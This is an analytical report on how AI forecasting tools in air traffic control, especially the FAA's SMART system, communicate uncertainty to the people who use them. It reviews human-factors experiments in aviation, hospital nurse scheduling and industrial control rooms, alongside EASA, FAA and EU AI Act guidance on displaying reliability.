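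SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. It draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the FAA intends to use it to plan hours, days and weeks ahead. SMART predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and recommends different routes or departure times.

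Several people handle a recommendation before it affects a flight. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* describes how FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward recommendations to the national command centre, which sends them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that the tool is for traffic managers, and that the AI does the computation while a person remains "the judge", as reported in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*

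In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, and so could not comment on how it would affect controllers. The union therefore can't say whether the forecasts appear in a form its members find useful.

Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, objected more strongly. On the day of the launch, he said that the FAA should not use constituents as "guinea pigs" and called on it to suspend the system. By 2 October, a conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of these worries, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. A week later, however, Beyer helped lead a letter from more than two dozen House Democrats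 asking for a pause. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, he wanted the FAA to prove the tool's reliability through controllers' feedback and independently verified tests.

The FAA answered mainly by describing the limits of SMART's role. In MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the agency says staff review every recommendation, local leaders can accept or decline it, and SMART cannot replace controllers. On 10 November, the FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route control centres. It said the system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

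That is fewer than four flights a day over the first 50 days. An average saving also doesn't show how many of those flights lost time or whether the recommendations that managers declined would have been worse.

At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford said the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that the tool was ready to expand. Bedford said that a safety officer was working on the project and that SMART was separate from the systems controllers use, but he named no specific benchmarks. In a letter a week earlier, 24 House Democrats had asked how the agency measures the reliability of SMART's recommendations.

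Bedford gave the example of a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture indicated, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find other routes. They might have, but a fair test would also count the days when SMART predicted a storm that arrived late or not at all. The example is also a good argument for showing uncertainty, because planners who saw that the storm might arrive an hour early could have prepared another route even if the central forecast was wrong.

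### What a reviewer would need to see

As of early December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published anything on how SMART shows forecast uncertainty. In the fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the agency promises "predictive insights on demand, capacity, and weather impacts" and continuously updated forecasts. In its June announcement, it describes a single display of weather and flight paths. Neither document mentions a range, a probability or a level of confidence. Press coverage of the launch, the expansion and the December hearing doesn't make clear how SMART shows uncertainty either.

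Public documents don't describe how SMART shows uncertainty, though it may well do so. The specialists in Washington might see a probability beside every forecast, but that probability might not reach the local manager who makes the decision. For example, a specialist might see a 60% chance that storms will close a route and forward a recommendation to move 12 flights. A local manager who received only the recommendation couldn't distinguish it from one based on a 95% chance. Human review is a weaker safeguard if the last reviewer can't see which recommendations are based on uncertain forecasts.

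A reviewer could judge SMART's handling of uncertainty with the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Screens and manuals for the specialists, the command centre and local managers | Whether each of them sees a range or probability, and what percentage a range covers |
| Coverage and calibration for each look-ahead time, with separate figures for storms | Whether the stated uncertainty is right when managers need it most |
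| Every recommendation, including those that managers declined, with the later outcome | How often following SMART saved or cost time |
| Acceptance rates for recommendations based on strong and weak forecasts | Whether managers' reliance changes with SMART's reliability |
| New results after each major software update | Whether earlier performance figures still apply |

Measuring the accuracy of congestion forecasts will be difficult, because managers act to prevent the congestion. In the data that Wanke and colleagues collected, sectors forecast to be five aircraft above the threshold ended up only one above it on average. The managers' actions probably caused most of that gap, so a simple comparison would count a useful warning as an error. The FAA could avoid this for part of the system by checking the weather forecasts separately, since delaying flights doesn't change the weather. For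 the rest, it could run SMART for a few regions without showing anyone the forecasts, and compare them with those from the existing tools on the same days.

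## Experiments with pilots, nurse schedulers and plant operators

The most direct test of whether showing uncertainty helps is to show it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they do. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, ran this test with 30 instructor pilots and a software tool for dealing with ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make the danger worse.

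### Pilots who could see when the tool was unsure

Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped detect and respond to icing. Fifteen pilots knew only the tool's overall reliability, which Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives as 70%. The other fifteen saw the tool's confidence in its current advice, updated continually, and its confidence in the previous four encounters.

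The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the tool's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the other pilots made twice as many errors on the main task and followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy.

The display could reduce pilots' errors even if the advice doesn't improve. Suppose the tool is right in 70 of 100 icing encounters: 54 of the 60 where its confidence is high, and 16 of the 40 where it is low. A pilot who always follows the advice will respond wrongly 30 times. A pilot who follows only the high-confidence advice will be wrong in 6 of those 60 encounters. If the pilot's own judgement is right in 60% of the other 40, that adds 16 errors, for a total of 22. If it is right in only 40% of them, the total is 30 again, so the display helps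 only pilots whose own judgement is better than the low-confidence advice.

The experiment provides less evidence about how much attention the confidence display demands. The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and all of them missed it, with or without the display. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price rightly objects that a test everyone fails can't reveal an extra burden.

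Like controllers, instructor pilots are aviation professionals who make quick decisions with serious consequences. The result is therefore evidence that people can use a display of uncertainty without hours to plan. But each pilot dealt with only one aircraft and one kind of hazard, and soon found out whether a response had worked. A controller with a dozen aircraft has less attention for each one.

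Price's own experiment did not find the same benefit. Participants chose a prescription drug plan with the help of a tool that recommended one. Some saw the tool's confidence as a number, a bar, a pie chart, a colour, a word or a face, and a control group was not shown it. Neither trust nor performance differed between the control group and the others. Price suspects that participants may have judged the tool by how often it was right and ignored the confidence display.

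In an earlier experiment by Spain and Bliss, which Price describes, people searching for targets followed a tool more when its stated confidence was 75% than when it was 50% or 25%. Price argues that this experiment also did not separate the tool's confidence from its reliability, because the stated confidence always matched how often a target was present.

*Presenting uncertainty in general aviation UIs for supporting decisions* (Frau, 2016) describes three case studies in light general aviation, which mostly means small private aircraft. It reports that showing uncertain data improved situation awareness, the user's grasp of what is happening. Frau adds that designers need to involve users or other experts to get this benefit, because they are unlikely to learn what they need to know otherwise. The thesis is also meant to help controllers, but their work is very different from that of small-aircraft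 pilots, and better awareness doesn't always lead to a better decision.

### Five outcomes to keep apart

A display could reduce stalls without giving users a better estimate of a tool's accuracy, or do the reverse. Researchers who ask whether showing uncertainty "works" may be measuring any of five things. A supervisor's workload forecast can illustrate them.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
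| Trust in the tool | Ask how dependable the supervisor considers the forecast |
| Confidence in a decision | Ask how sure the supervisor is that one controller will be enough |
| Reliance when the tool is right | Count how often the supervisor acts on forecasts that prove right |
| Reliance when the tool is wrong | Count how often the supervisor acts on forecasts that prove wrong |
| Task performance | Count overloads and unnecessary calls for a second controller |

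Appropriate trust requires high reliance on a tool when it is right and low reliance when it is wrong. Researchers often merge these two kinds of reliance into a single rate of agreement, which can hide a large difference between users. Suppose a tool gives right advice 80 times and wrong advice 20 times. One user follows 70 pieces of right advice and 10 of wrong advice, while another follows 60 and 20. Both agree with the tool 80 times, but the second user accepted all of its mistakes and the first accepted half.

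*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier icing experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display of the icing condition, and nine had a display of the actions to take. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than the pilots with no aid, particularly if the display gave commands or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Averaging the results over all the approaches would have hidden much of this harm.

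### A staffing forecast for a hospital ward

The closest parallel to staffing a control room is nurse scheduling in a hospital. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) presents a tool that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. The tool converts the predicted care into the number of nurses needed on each shift, so that a planner can compare the forecast with the current plan.

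Sixteen staff at one hospital each tried three forecast displays: the forecast alone, the forecast with a shaded 95% prediction interval, and the forecast with both the interval and a view of how earlier forecasts had turned out. Twelve of the staff were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses.

For each design, participants answered questions about an 11-day period, such as which days needed action and which had the lowest demand. They then rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7 and filled in a trust questionnaire. The performance column below averages scores on the three questions that were the same for every design. The score combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only if a participant names all the right days and no others.

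| Design | Decision confidence | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 5.00 | 0.81 | 4.97 |
| With prediction interval | 3.94 | 0.79 | 4.80 |
| With interval and past performance | 4.44 | 0.80 | 5.00 |

Confidence differed significantly between the designs (F(2, 21.36) = 5.68, p = .011). The clearest difference was the drop in confidence after Rollwagen and colleagues added the interval. Trust didn't change significantly, and people who answered more accurately weren't more confident.

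Adding past performance did not clearly restore the lost confidence. The average rose by half a point, but this design did not differ significantly from either of the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap between this design and the forecast alone was 0.57 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.2. The original drop, adjusted the same way, was 1.1 points, so past performance may have restored anywhere from none to all of the lost confidence. Participants also always used this design last, so practice may explain some of the rise. One participant said that by the third time they were "already feeling a little more confident".

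Many participants misread the prediction interval. When asked which days had the least uncertain demand, participants scored 0.38 with the interval and 0.28 with past performance added. For the most uncertain absences, the scores were 0.31 and 0.50. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the shaded band instead of looking at its width. Suppose a ward will need 7 to 9 nurses on Monday and 2 to 8 on Tuesday. Someone who looks for the peak will call Monday more uncertain, although Tuesday's interval is three times as wide. The mistakes continued even though an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

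Some participants who understood the band still didn't know how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan some spare staff, but saw little use in the information for an experienced planner. Of 44 comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation, 23 were negative and five were positive.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with a written warning and a recommended action when uncertainty passes a threshold. A supervisor might see "Traffic at 12:30 very uncertain: keep a second controller available". They have not tested whether such messages work better. They also made the intervals by hand to suit the questions, so the study tested how people read intervals, not whether a real forecast could supply accurate ones.

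Ward managers, like group supervisors, use a forecast of demand to decide how many people they need. But wards usually plan shifts four to ten weeks ahead, whereas a supervisor can watch the traffic build and change the plan within minutes. Controllers also spend their working lives reading changing displays, so they may be less likely to confuse the height of a band with its width. Someone would have to test this before relying on it.

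### When lower confidence is an improvement

Whether a display has failed by making people less confident depends on how confident they should have been.

In the earlier staffing example, the supervisor should act whenever the chance of an overload is above 10%. Suppose a supervisor sees a single-number forecast, feels 95% sure that one controller will be enough, and leaves the sector combined. If the true chance that one controller will be enough is only 80%, this is a mistake, and an interval that lowers the supervisor's confidence to 80% will correct it. But if the 95% was accurate, the same loss of confidence will lead the supervisor to bring in a colleague unnecessarily.

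To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record participants' confidence in each decision and compare it with the outcome. A good display should lower confidence when the interval is wide and leave it unchanged or raise it when the interval is narrow. Rollwagen and colleagues collected only one rating for each design, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened.

The stable performance scores show that the interval did little harm to participants' reading of the forecast, but they don't measure whether it would lead to better plans. Participants could find the days with the lowest demand without looking at the interval, and the tool highlighted the days that needed action. They also never had to choose a staffing level and deal with the consequences.

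Some of the lost confidence probably came from confusion about the chart, which can make a planner hesitate as much when the interval is narrow as when it is wide. Healthy doubt about the forecast would have been a better result, but a rating of 3.94 could reflect either.

### Paper mill operators want reasons and a track record

Operators in the process industry work in conditions closer to a controller's, in shift teams that watch screens in a control room. For *Designing for Uncertainty in AI*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ljungberg and Kjellberg (2026) interviewed six operators at a paper mill and observed one at a pulp mill. They then built a prototype, which four operators tried.

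The prototype helps operators decide when to start bleaching pulp. Starting too early wastes chemicals, but starting too late costs more, so operators tend to start early. Traffic managers face a similar imbalance when storms might block a route. A forecast of the pulp's brightness could let the operators wait longer, but only if they know how far to trust it.

The operators wanted to see how confident the system was and how accurate its past predictions had been. They also wanted reasons for its predictions, and one said, "I would want to know it takes the right parameters into account". Ljungberg and Kjellberg therefore put the main inputs at the top of the screen. Below them, the prototype shows confidence as a percentage and a gauge, and uncertainty as a blurred area around the forecast. Further explanations appear when the operator points at an icon, and a separate screen shows past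 accuracy. Operators can also change an input, such as the raw material, to see how the forecast responds.

The four operators liked the prototype, whereas most of the controllers in the SafeOPS interviews did not want a percentage. The difference may come from the time available, because the paper mill forecast extends hours ahead. It may also come from how the studies were done, because the six operators interviewed at the paper mill did not yet use a predictive system and were describing what they expected to need. In an earlier industrial project called EXPLAIN, operators had difficulty interpreting displays of uncertainty.

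Ljungberg and Kjellberg did not compare their prototype with a version that hid the uncertainty, and nobody used it to run a bleaching process. Their study is useful evidence of what operators ask for, but it can't show whether seeing the uncertainty would help them time the bleaching better.

The hospital study gives a reason to test such requests. In its second part, participants considered six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with a short reason for each change and once without, in either order. Most of those who engaged with the explanations found them useful. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed.

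Eye tracking did show a difference when explanations were on the screen. The share of viewing time that participants spent on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%. The explanations may have saved them some work or distracted them from the plan they needed to check. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that people took the explanations as reassurance without examining them closely. The researchers did not report acceptance of good and bad suggestions separately, so the average can't show whether the explanations helped people tell them apart.

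A record of past performance also has to be long enough to be informative. As calculated earlier, a tool that fails one time in seven can still make 20 correct forecasts in a row, and the hospital tool showed only about ten days of its record.

### Second thoughts in three computer games

*Trusting AI* (Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel, 2025) used a larger sample but a much simpler task. It analysed answers from 147 online participants, 93 of them recruited through a marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants chose moves in nine still scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football penalty game. They first saw a prediction without its uncertainty, such as one arrow for a ghost's most likely path. Then they saw the same scene with several possible paths, where thicker arrows meant higher probabilities, and chose again.

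A third of the participants (48) changed their move in more than half of the scenes. People with more gaming experience were more likely to do so, perhaps because they knew better how to use the probabilities. But Reyes and colleagues did not score whether the new moves were better. They also had no group that saw each scene twice without the uncertainty, so some people may have changed their minds just because they got a second look.

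When shades of colour showed the uncertainty, 56% of people changed their moves, compared with 24% for different sizes and 11% for transparency. Colour was used only in the penalties game, size only in Pac-Man and transparency only in Minesweeper, so these figures don't establish that colour has the strongest effect.

Trust rose for 48% of participants and confidence for 44%. Reyes and colleagues report that trust fell for the other 52% and confidence for the other 56%, but these groups must include people who reported no change, because the median change among participants with a positive attitude to AI was zero. Trust rose more on average among the 43 people with a negative attitude. The experiment can't show whether the extra trust was appropriate, because people had made the "AI" predictions by hand and there was no real system whose reliability could be compared with participants' trust.

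Reyes and colleagues also report that 31% of those 43 people (about 13) found the uncertainty display useful, but this does not mean that most of the whole sample found it useless. The paper's usefulness scores are hard to interpret because one set of results gives an average of about 7 out of 10 for people with positive and negative attitudes alike, while another gives 5.1 for the positive group and 7.4 for the negative group.

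Of these samples, the game players are the least like working controllers. They had no professional training in the task, no responsibility for anyone's safety and no ongoing experience with the tool. The experiment shows that displaying uncertainty can prompt some people to reconsider, and this may be true of controllers too, but its percentages should not be applied to them.

### Two formats for the same wrong answer

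To measure how much people rely on a tool when it is wrong, researchers need cases in which they know it is wrong. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, included two such cases in an online experiment with 104 people, about half of them students. Participants matched customers' emails with prepared replies, which an AI had ranked by how likely they were to fit. The AI ranked the right reply first for eight of the ten emails and second for the other two.

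One group saw the AI's scores as decimal numbers, and the other saw them as traffic lights. Both groups saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether displaying it is better than leaving it out. It does show how much the format can matter when the AI is wrong.

| Emails | Correct answers with traffic lights | Correct answers with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with the right reply ranked first | 92% | 95% |
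| One with a wrong reply at 0.50 and the right one at 0.24 | 84% | 96% |
| One with a wrong reply at 0.57 and the right one at 0.43 | 88% | 66% |

For the email with scores of 0.50 and 0.24, the traffic lights marked the wrong reply yellow and the right one red, which may have discouraged people from choosing the right one. For the email with scores of 0.57 and 0.43, both replies were yellow, so people had to compare them on their own. The group shown numbers had a reason to prefer the wrong reply. Averaged over the two emails, the groups look similar, with 86% correct for traffic lights and 81% for numbers, but each format did clearly better on one email.

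Markus and colleagues point out that the emails also differed in difficulty. Two emails are also too few to show which format is generally safer. An experiment with controllers would have the same trouble collecting enough cases. To see how controllers respond to 20 wrong forecasts from a tool that is right 90% of the time, researchers would have to show them about 200 forecasts. Researchers could save time by including a larger share of wrong forecasts, but controllers might then learn to distrust the tool more than they would at work.

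## What official guidance asks a display to say about reliability

Aviation regulators advise developers to give users some indication of how reliable a tool is, but this advice is not yet binding. Regulators have not prescribed a format for showing a forecast's uncertainty, and experiments have not established which format is best. In Europe, the advice comes from Issue 2 of the concept paper on machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. In the United States, *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019), written for the FAA, gives similar guidelines.

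### EASA's objectives for machine learning

EASA's paper lists numbered objectives for organisations seeking approval for a tool. The system should be able to deliver "an indication of the level of confidence" in its output, based on measurements or a calculation of the uncertainty (EXP-04). It should also detect when its inputs leave the conditions under which the developer can vouch for its performance (EXP-05), when its outputs fall outside set limits (EXP-06), and when confidence falls below a set level (EXP-07).

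None of this necessarily puts anything on a controller's screen. EXP-04 is in the part of the paper about understanding a model during development and after operations, not the part about what users see. A tool could calculate and log its confidence in every forecast but still show the controller only a single forecast value. EASA suggests meeting EXP-07 by including the confidence level in explanations "as needed", and under EXP-10 the applicant works out how much explanation each output needs.

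Other objectives concern users, who according to EASA include controllers and room supervisors (its term for group supervisors). Explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and let users judge whether an output is appropriate (EXP-12). More detail should be available on request (EXP-16). Users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19), and their training should include procedures for low confidence and untested conditions (EXP-18).

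EASA expects explanations to be short when time is critical and fuller when the workload is low, much as controllers in the SafeOPS interviews wanted. EASA also suggests adjusting the detail to users' trust, because people who trust a system may accept less explanation. But a supervisor who trusts a poor forecast too much could then get the least help in noticing its faults.

How much explanation EASA expects also depends on the tool's level. Level 1A tools leave the user's work essentially unchanged, and EASA sees no need for new kinds of explanation beyond existing interface design rules. Level 1B tools, such as an arrival manager with an improved landing sequence, change how the user makes decisions and need explanations. A supplier could argue that replacing an old workload number with a new one is Level 1A. If the tool also recommended when to split a sector, Level 1B would fit better.

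For Level 1A, EASA relies on existing rules, which are detailed for cockpits but nearly absent for control rooms. EASA notes that Regulation 2017/373, the EU's common rules for air traffic services, contains no human-factors requirements for equipment design. The regulation requires a provider that changes its systems to assess the safety of the change, including its human elements, but the assessment need not examine whether people can read a display correctly. EASA instead refers developers to voluntary methods from SESAR and EUROCONTROL.

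Issue 2 also covers only machine learning, so it might not apply to a forecast that multiplies probabilities by historical rates, as the London one does, even though users of such a forecast face the same problem.

### Proposals that have not yet become rules

EASA describes Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives, not as "definitive or detailed guidance", but it may still refer to the objectives when it assesses a particular project.

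Binding rules are in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes it as a response to the EU's AI Act that could later support AI in other areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026 to carry this general framework into the rules for each area. For air traffic control, the second proposal matters most because the rules EASA plans to amend include Regulation 2017/373 and those on ground equipment and controller licensing.

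In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI. The list included no second proposal, but it did include a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, which was published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and more autonomous systems.

### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

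The EU's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but it affects air traffic control mainly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take into account the Act's strictest requirements, those for high-risk systems, when they write aviation rules for AI "safety components". A company selling a workload forecast will therefore mostly have to follow whatever aviation rules result.

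The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, changed the timetable in 2026. The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text that the EU institutions agreed is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

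| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110 of the AI Act, including Article 108 on aviation |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems classified through the product laws in Annex I |

The two later dates do not set a deadline for aviation's own rules. For sectors that the Act covers mainly through their own laws, the Omnibus's preamble states only that equivalent requirements will follow "in due course".

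The preamble also narrows the meaning of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience do not count. A provider could therefore market the same workload forecast as protection against overloading controllers, which sounds like a safety function, or as a way to use staff efficiently, which may not count as one. Even for a high-risk system, Article 15 requires the provider to state its accuracy in the instructions for use, which the supervisor may not have open when reading the forecast.

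### The American handbook

Zingale and Woroch wrote their handbook for developers of tools that help controllers and traffic managers choose or evaluate solutions. They drew on published research, experiments with novices and interviews with six volunteers from the FAA's workshops on traffic management tools. The handbook is not FAA certification policy, so it does not by itself require the agency to show uncertainty in a newer system such as SMART.

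Its guidelines on reliability are more direct than EASA's. The guidance is that developers should tell users how reliable or certain a recommendation is, and that the main display should prominently show the conditions under which the tool is more or less reliable. One heading gives the purpose as building trust, but the text beneath it refers to "appropriate levels of trust", which is a better aim.

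Zingale and Woroch support this advice with an experiment by Wiegmann, in which people could accept or reject advice that was right 80% of the time. They did not know this figure. Some accepted about 95% of the advice, while others accepted about 82%, roughly matching its reliability, and did worse. The arithmetic shows why. If people reject advice at random, and rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer, their accuracy is:

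share accepted × 0.8 + share rejected × 0.2

This comes to 77% for the first group and 69% for the second. Accepting all of the tool's advice would give 80%. Knowing the tool's overall reliability would have helped the second group, and a training course could have taught them this. To do better than 80%, people would need some sign of which advice was doubtful, as half the pilots in the icing experiment had.

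Zingale and Woroch also report a study they ran with Masalonis, in which participants used a tool to reroute simulated traffic. The tool ran one of two algorithms, each more reliable for flights in one direction, and a line of text at the top of the screen named the algorithm in use. Half the participants had learned what the names meant, and the text helped only them. The benefit of training appeared when the workload was high, which is encouraging for busy control rooms, although the participants had no air traffic experience.

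The Corridor Integrated Weather System, an American tool for traffic managers, calculates the accuracy of the storm forecasts it made 30, 60 and 120 minutes earlier. Some managers display these scores to decide how much to trust the current forecast. The scores measure recent performance, so they could still be high when a new kind of storm arrives.

Under another guideline, a tool should give a recommendation only if it is at least 70% reliable. This is hard to apply to a workload number, because someone first has to decide how close a forecast must be to count as correct. If a forecast's errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of two aircraft pairs, it is within one pair of the outcome 38% of the time, within two pairs 68% and within three pairs 87%. The forecast would therefore meet the guideline if the allowed error were three pairs, but not if it were one or two.

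Zingale and Woroch recommend that training explain what the tool is for, how it works and when it is unreliable, and then have users practice with examples and with failures of the tool. They and their colleagues reviewed existing courses for traffic management tools and found that the materials did not usually cover reliability. Users also complained that courses taught them which buttons to press without explaining why.

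### Applying the guidance to a single number

Suppose a company offers an EU control centre a machine-learning tool that forecasts each sector's workload 45 minutes ahead. The screen shows "5" for 12:30, meaning five pairs of aircraft that the controller will have to separate or watch. The company could add an interval ("2 to 9, 90% probability"), a label ("low reliability"), or a notice that traffic or weather is outside the tested conditions. It could also leave the screen unchanged and rely on manuals and training to explain the forecast's reliability.

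The table gives one reading of the European and American texts. Neither EASA nor the FAA has ruled on such a case.

| Requirement | Interval | Reliability label | Notice of untested conditions | Manuals and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA EXP-04: be able to indicate confidence | Yes | Yes, if based on measured errors | No | No |
| EASA EXP-05 and EXP-06: detect inputs or outputs outside set limits | No | No | Yes, if it covers both | No |
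| EASA EXP-07: detect low confidence | Yes, with a maximum width | Yes, with a cut-off | No | No |
| EASA EXP-11 and EXP-12: explain the output clearly enough to judge it | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| EASA EXP-18: teach procedures for low confidence and untested conditions | No | No | No | Yes |
| EASA EXP-19: tell users about unsafe operating conditions | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| FAA 2.1.2 and 2.1.3: give reliability information | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
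| FAA 2.1.5: show when the tool is more or less reliable | Partly | Yes, if it names the conditions | Partly | No |
| FAA 2.1.6: give the factors behind a recommendation | No | No | No | No |
| FAA 2.1.8: show the tool's status and any failure | No | No | Partly | No |
| FAA 2.2.3: train users on reliability | No | No | No | Yes |

The tool would need more than one addition to meet every requirement. To explain why the forecast is five, it would also need something like a list of the flights responsible, which the supervisor could open on request.

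An interval can satisfy EXP-04 but not EXP-11, under which EASA expects users to perceive and understand explanations correctly. If supervisors misread the interval the way many of the hospital staff did in the nurse scheduling study, the company would have failed to communicate the uncertainty despite calculating it correctly.

A notice of untested conditions cannot replace an interval either. The delayed flow in the earlier example, which brings either ten pairs or none, could occur on an ordinary day with every input inside its tested range, so the notice would stay off even though the forecast of five was certain to be wrong. An interval can also mislead without a notice. If a nearby airport closes and traffic takes routes the developer never tested, the tool might calculate a narrow interval from past errors that no longer apply. A sensible design would then show the notice and remove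 the interval, or at least mark the interval as unreliable.

EXP-05 covers both the range of inputs and their distribution, which makes the notice harder to build because checking each input separately would miss rare combinations. For example, fourteen aircraft in the sector and a strong west wind may each be within the tested range, but the developer may have seen them together only twice.

The company might also avoid most of the requirements by keeping the tool simple. A tool that shows only a number may count as Level 1A in Europe, and a supplier who described it as an aid to efficiency could argue that it is not a safety component. Zingale and Woroch define decision support tools as ones that go beyond providing information, so the handbook may not strictly cover it either. But a supervisor who sees "5" and leaves one controller in charge has acted on the forecast much as they would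 have acted on a recommendation.

### Choices left to the developer

EASA does not specify whether confidence should appear as a number, a band, a word or a colour. It also sets no minimum confidence level and no coverage for an interval, so a developer could choose any percentage for the interval and report only its average coverage. Zingale and Woroch suggest green for more reliable and yellow for less reliable, or bars and circles filled to different levels, but say these examples are not design recommendations. On a workload display, supervisors could mistake a green reliability marker for a sign of light traffic.

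The guidance also doesn't settle when to show the information. Zingale and Woroch want the conditions that affect reliability on the main display, with the reasons for a recommendation available on request. EASA leaves the timing of explanations to the applicant, who should consider how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. It also lets users choose the amount of detail if the tool offers that option, so one supervisor might see the interval all day while another on the same shift never opens it.

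Under EASA's EXP-08 and EXP-09, the applicant should provide a way to record the results of the confidence checks, along with enough data to follow trends and to reconstruct the tool's inputs and outputs when it behaves unexpectedly. If the records also included every forecast, its interval and the eventual workload, the control centre could itself check the intervals' coverage on calm and stormy days.
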